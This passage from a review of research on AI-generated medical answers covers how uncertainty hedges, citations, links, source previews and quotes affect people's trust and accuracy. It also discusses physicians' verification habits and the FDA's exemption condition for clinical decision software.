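| Group | Agreed with the AI's answer | Right overall | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong |
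|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| AI, general hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| AI, first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | 77.9% | 64.7% |

First-person hedges raised accuracy by about nine percentage points, mostly because people accepted fewer wrong answers. The smaller gain from general hedges was not statistically significant. On the questions the AI got wrong, neither kind of hedge brought people's accuracy close to that of the group without AI.

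The group without AI did best overall, but that result depends on how often the AI was wrong. If people had reacted the same way to a more accurate AI, the unhedged answers would have helped once it was right more than about 75% of the time.

The hedges were placed at random, so they appeared on right answers as often as on wrong ones. They probably still helped because they made people warier of the whole system. In the first-person group, accuracy was about the same on answers without a hedge (74%) as on answers with one (76%).

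General wariness helps when a system is wrong half the time but could do harm when it is usually right, which is a strong reason to hedge only the claims that warrant it. In the group with general hedges, a hedge lowered people's accuracy from 94.8% to 83.1% when the AI's answer was correct and raised it from 32.8% to 48.0% when the answer was wrong. If people reacted the same way to an AI that was right nine times in ten, putting this hedge on every answer would lower their accuracy from about 89% to 80%.

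The first-person wording also made people less willing to use the system again. They rated their willingness at 2.91 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.25 in the group that saw no hedges. A company that chose its wording by customer satisfaction would probably drop the first-person version, even though it helped people most.

### What readers infer from wording and length

Small changes in wording can greatly affect how much people rely on an answer. Zhou and colleagues found that people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68% of those that began "I would answer it's", and 84% of those that began "I am sure it's". People relied on 52% of answers that began "I'm pretty sure it's" but 84% of those that began "I'm pretty confident it's", though most writers would treat these two phrases as the same. Each percentage probably comes from only about 25 ratings, so the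 large differences are more reliable than the small ones.

Without phrases that signal uncertainty, readers are poor at spotting a model's errors. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people answers to exam and trivia questions from three older models, including GPT-3.5, and asked them to estimate the chance that each answer was right. With ordinary explanations, their estimates separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.59 to 0.60, where 0.5 is chance. The models' internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78 on the same questions, so they contained useful information about errors that the explanations did not convey.

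Participants were also more confident in long explanations, typically of 64 to 115 words, than in short ones of 24 to 34 words, and they were least confident when they saw only a sentence such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". But the long explanations did not help them detect errors, with an AUROC of 0.54 compared with 0.57 for the single sentence. A chatbot that adds three paragraphs of background to its advice about ibuprofen may therefore gain readers' trust without helping them judge whether the advice is correct.

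Steyvers and colleagues then selected the responses in which the hedge happened to match the model's internal confidence. In these, people's estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers were no more accurate. Participants usually knew little about the topics, and they gave the model's answer in 82% of all responses to the multiple-choice questions. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer would have been right 39% of the time.

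This seems to conflict with the gain that Kim and colleagues found, but their participants could search the internet. They reported doing so for 34% of answers with a first-person hedge and 23% of those without one. Readers who see a hedge learn that the answer may be wrong, but they still need somewhere to find a better one. A hedge may therefore help patients more if it comes with a specific source to check, such as a pharmacist or a good web page.

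### Trust in links that are wrong

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) found, in a randomised experiment with 4,927 US adults, that reference links increased people's trust in AI answers and their willingness to share them. The effect was the same whether the links were valid or were broken, invalid or made up. It was larger among people with less education, who may also find a medical source harder to check. The answers came from Google's AI Overviews for nine searches, most of them about public policy, though one was about how often adults need vaccines.

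The same experiment tested coloured highlighting that showed the AI's confidence in each passage. The highlighting lowered trust both when it marked only doubtful passages in orange and when it marked confident passages in green. Li and Aral measured trust and willingness to share, so their results don't show whether highlighting led anyone to a better judgment.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask ChatGPT ten questions of their choice and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each group saw answers with zero, one or five citations. For some participants, the researchers replaced the relevant citations with random ones from other people's questions. Participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, even when the citations were random. They trusted answers with five citations no more than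 answers with one.

Random citations led to less trust than relevant ones, whereas Li and Aral found no such difference between valid and invalid links. Readers in the ChatGPT experiment saw only a number in brackets until they moved the mouse over it to reveal the page's address. Those who never did so could not tell that a citation was irrelevant.

### How often people open links

Ding and colleagues found that participants checked citations in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them (9.8%), and more than half of the participants never checked any. Even these figures overstate how many people verified an answer, because inspecting a citation with the mouse counted as a check whether or not the participant read the cited page.

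People who checked the sources reported less trust in the answer. It is unclear which caused the other, since doubtful readers may be more likely to check, and finding an irrelevant page would make anyone more doubtful. Li and Aral found that people with more trust in AI search clicked more but spent less time evaluating the results, so clicking isn't always a sign of scepticism.

In the medical experiment, people clicked at least one link for 31% to 35% of questions, depending on the group. They were paid to answer hard questions, which may have encouraged them to look further than someone with a headache would. The researchers' statistical model estimated that a typical participant clicked a link for only 3% to 7% of questions, so a minority probably did most of the clicking.

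The same participants said that they had based their answer on their own reading of the linked sources for 64% to 72% of questions, about twice as often as they had clicked a link. Some may have counted reading the list of links as reading the sources. One explained that if a link's title gave the same answer as the AI, "then I assumed it was the right answer". Surveys that ask patients whether they check a chatbot's sources may therefore overstate how often they do.

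None of these experiments followed patients who were asking about their own symptoms. Worry might make these patients check more, or make them more willing to accept the first reassuring answer.

### Clinicians' trust in sourced answers

Clinicians prefer answers they can trace to a source. Carl and colleagues compared ChatGPT with UroBot, a urology chatbot that searches guidelines, in *Enhancing clinicians' trust in large language models via transparent source attribution* (2026). UroBot places references within its answers and shows a preview of the source text. In a randomised study, 30 urologists assessed both chatbots on ten cancer cases. They rated UroBot's sources as verifiable 84% of the time, compared with 35% for ChatGPT's, and consistently trusted UroBot more.

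UroBot also gave correct recommendations more often than ChatGPT (73% compared with 50%). The urologists may have trusted it more because its advice was better, so the study can't show how much the sources contributed. ChatGPT was also a weak comparison because about 28% of its citations led to something outdated or nonexistent.

A larger trial found an even bigger rise in trust. In *Atomic Fact-Checking Increases Clinician Trust in Large Language Model Recommendations*, Adams, Marx and colleagues (2026) collected 7,476 ratings of cancer treatment recommendations from 356 clinicians. Atomic fact-checking, which links each claim to a guideline, raised the share of clinicians who expressed trust from 26.9% to 66.5%. More traditional ways of explaining a recommendation had effects about a quarter to half as large.

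Some of that extra trust may be misplaced, because the method missed about half of the false claims in most of the tests by Vladika and colleagues. A guideline link does harm if it makes clinicians trust an error more when the method has missed it. Several of the researchers who ran the trial also helped develop the method, so an independent test that counts the errors clinicians catch would be especially valuable.

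### When a citation seems to support a wrong answer

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured physicians' decisions instead of their trust. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease. They first answered alone, then saw an answer from CORA, an assistant that searches medical texts, along with the passages it cited. They had to judge whether each passage supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own answer.

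Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% when they answered unaided to 82.6% when they reconsidered with CORA. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Part of the gain may have come from thinking again, since no comparison group reconsidered the questions without CORA.

What the physicians thought of the citations closely matched what they did next:

| When the physician and CORA disagreed | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to support CORA |
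|---|---|---|
| CORA was right, and the physician switched to its answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| CORA was wrong, and the physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

The second row is worrying because physicians gave up a right answer in 15 of 23 cases when a citation seemed to support a wrong one. When they saw no support for the wrong answer, they almost always kept their own right one. These physicians had read the passages, with the relevant sentences highlighted, so the problem can occur even when people read the sources.

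On average, physicians would still do better following the citations than ignoring them. When the citations appeared to support CORA's answer, physicians corrected 93 errors and abandoned 15 right answers. CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most physicians saw support, compared with 65.8% of the others.

The study does not prove that the citations changed the physicians' minds. Chanda and colleagues didn't control how supportive each passage was, and the physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer. A physician already convinced by the answer might have read an ambiguous passage as support. The 34.8% figure also comes from only 23 decisions, and its 95% confidence interval is 17% to 53%.

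The researchers argue that no source could have supported a wrong answer, but an outdated or mistaken textbook could. Perhaps more often, a passage discusses the right disease or drug but lacks the fact that settles the question. The researchers propose an experiment to measure how much of the effect the citations cause. It would pair right and wrong answers with passages that support them, contradict them or only share their subject, or with no passage.

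Experience seems to help people resist an AI's mistakes. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes research in which experienced primary care physicians resisted these mistakes better than less experienced users did. Experts can check an explanation against what they already know, while other people may treat the explanation itself as evidence. Clinicians also deferred more when they saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own view. CORA's users had to commit to an answer first, which may have helped them resist its errors, but patients usually ask a chatbot because they don't have an answer yet.

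### How primary care physicians check answers

Physicians' checks of language model answers are often quick and informal. For *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, Super, Bawa and Asan (2026) interviewed 15 primary care physicians in the United States and the Netherlands between February and June 2025. All had used language models at work, and a third had a major IT role or specialist IT knowledge, so they were probably more familiar with the models than most of their colleagues.

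Interviewees described rereading the output, asking the model further questions and comparing its answer with their own knowledge. One Dutch physician said that "you have to use your own gut" to tell a suitable answer from a strange one. Gut feeling works best on subjects a physician knows well, but several interviewees used the models for rare or difficult cases. The model may also repeat its mistake when asked again.

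Some people also looked at the references. One chose Perplexity because it shows its sources, and became suspicious of an answer if it relied on a site he considered unreliable. Judging the site is a sensible first filter, but SourceCheckup showed that even a reputable page may not support the claim it is cited for.

The most thorough check in the interviews used a guidebook as evidence independent of the model and its sources. A Dutch physician had a very ill patient and didn't know what was wrong, so with her consent he described the case to a model. It suggested a rare disease, which he looked up in his guidebook and found to be correct.

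Other physicians explained why they still valued conventional references. One said he could return to a textbook or to UpToDate later, but would not keep a record of the references in a chatbot's answer. He also thought that if he had to defend a decision in court, "ChatGPT told me to do it" would sound much worse than citing a standard textbook. Another feared that colleagues would get used to accepting suggestions and miss a wrong one.

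### What signals cost readers

The most obvious drawback is the added time. People in the medical experiment spent an average of 2.13 minutes on each question with unhedged AI answers and 1.57 minutes without AI. Answers with a general hedge took about 23 seconds longer than those without one. Those seconds are worth spending to avoid a harmful drug combination, but they add up for a clinician with dozens of questions a day. *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (Du, Paluch and colleagues, 2024) describes a doctor who said that checking GPT-4's answers took more effort than making the diagnosis without it.

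Checking sources is also harder for some people than for others. Peng and Feng distinguish evidence that is technically available from evidence that the intended reader can follow with reasonable effort. A link to an English-language journal makes evidence available to almost everyone, but far fewer people can follow it. People with little time, poor internet access or no medical training have the most to gain from a reliable signal and the most trouble checking one.

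Hedges can also cause needless alarm or lead people to reject good advice. Some of the primary care physicians worried that patients would misinterpret medical information from a chatbot and become anxious. None of the experiments described here measured anxiety, but the fall from 94.8% to 83.1% on correct answers with a general hedge shows that unnecessary doubt can lead people to make worse decisions. For example, a patient told that paracetamol is only "possibly" safer than ibuprofen might take the ibuprofen.

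Repeated warnings may lose their meaning. When Kim and colleagues asked people why the system had expressed uncertainty, 102 of 186 said it had struggled with that particular question, which is the useful interpretation. A few thought the hedges were there to avoid blame, or because the system was not allowed to give medical advice without a caveat. Readers who take a hedge for legal protection have little reason to check the claim, and more people might see hedges that way if every answer carried one.

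Information about a system's quality can reassure people who haven't absorbed it. In *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management* (Hussain, 2024), physicians saw a machine-learning model's predictions for 12 invented patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. After viewing disclosures about the model's quality, they rated it as more reliable, but most could not describe how it had been validated. The tool was not a chatbot, but a long notice about a chatbot's testing could easily have the same effect. In the study by Du and colleagues, GPT-4's disclosure of its limitations was one reason a patient might trust it.

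### Whether quotes make checking easier

Developers can answer many of these objections by quoting the source beside each claim, so that readers don't have to open a page and search it. A reader could then see at once that the source for the claim that paracetamol is safer includes the word "usually". In the Johns Hopkins test, models could copy such quotes accurately, but the quotes often supported only part of a sentence. An attentive reader could notice the unsupported part, which is almost impossible with only a link.

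Three of the studies with clinicians come close to testing this idea. UroBot's text previews were associated with much higher verifiability ratings, and claim-by-claim links to guidelines raised trust. But ratings don't show whether clinicians caught more errors or worked faster. The dermatology study did measure decisions, and physicians often accepted a wrong answer that seemed to have support, even though they saw highlighted passages next to the answer and had to judge each one.

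None of these studies compared quotes with ordinary links while keeping the answers the same. A direct test would show one group of patients answers with a quote beside each claim and another group the same answers with links instead. Some claims would be wrong or overstate their source. Researchers would measure how many of these each group caught, how many correct claims it rejected and how long it took. For now, the case for quotes rests on the reasonable assumption that people check more when checking is easy.

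### The FDA's condition for clinical software

US law already gives some developers a reason to show the basis of their software's advice. A 2016 amendment to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act exempts certain software that supports medical decisions from regulation as a medical device by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). To qualify, the software must let health care professionals independently review the basis of its recommendations, and its developer must not intend them to rely primarily on those recommendations. Other conditions exclude, for example, software that analyses medical images.

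The FDA revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. The guidance recommends that developers explain in plain language how the software reaches its recommendations, which data it uses and how they validated it. It also recommends pointing out relevant gaps, such as missing information about the patient. If developers followed this guidance, clinicians would learn about an assistant's sources and some of its uncertainty.

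The condition makes review possible but doesn't ensure that the review works. Physicians in Hussain's study could barely describe the validation they had read about, and those who used CORA still gave up some correct answers. A developer could therefore meet the condition with a product whose errors clinicians rarely catch, and would need to test it with real users to find out whether they do.

The exemption covers only software for health care professionals, so a product that gives recommendations to patients or their carers can't qualify, however clearly it shows its sources. The exemption's condition therefore doesn't require a chatbot to show the basis of its answer to someone who takes sertraline and asks about ibuprofen. A consumer chatbot is not necessarily a medical device, though, because the legal definition depends largely on the developer's intended use.
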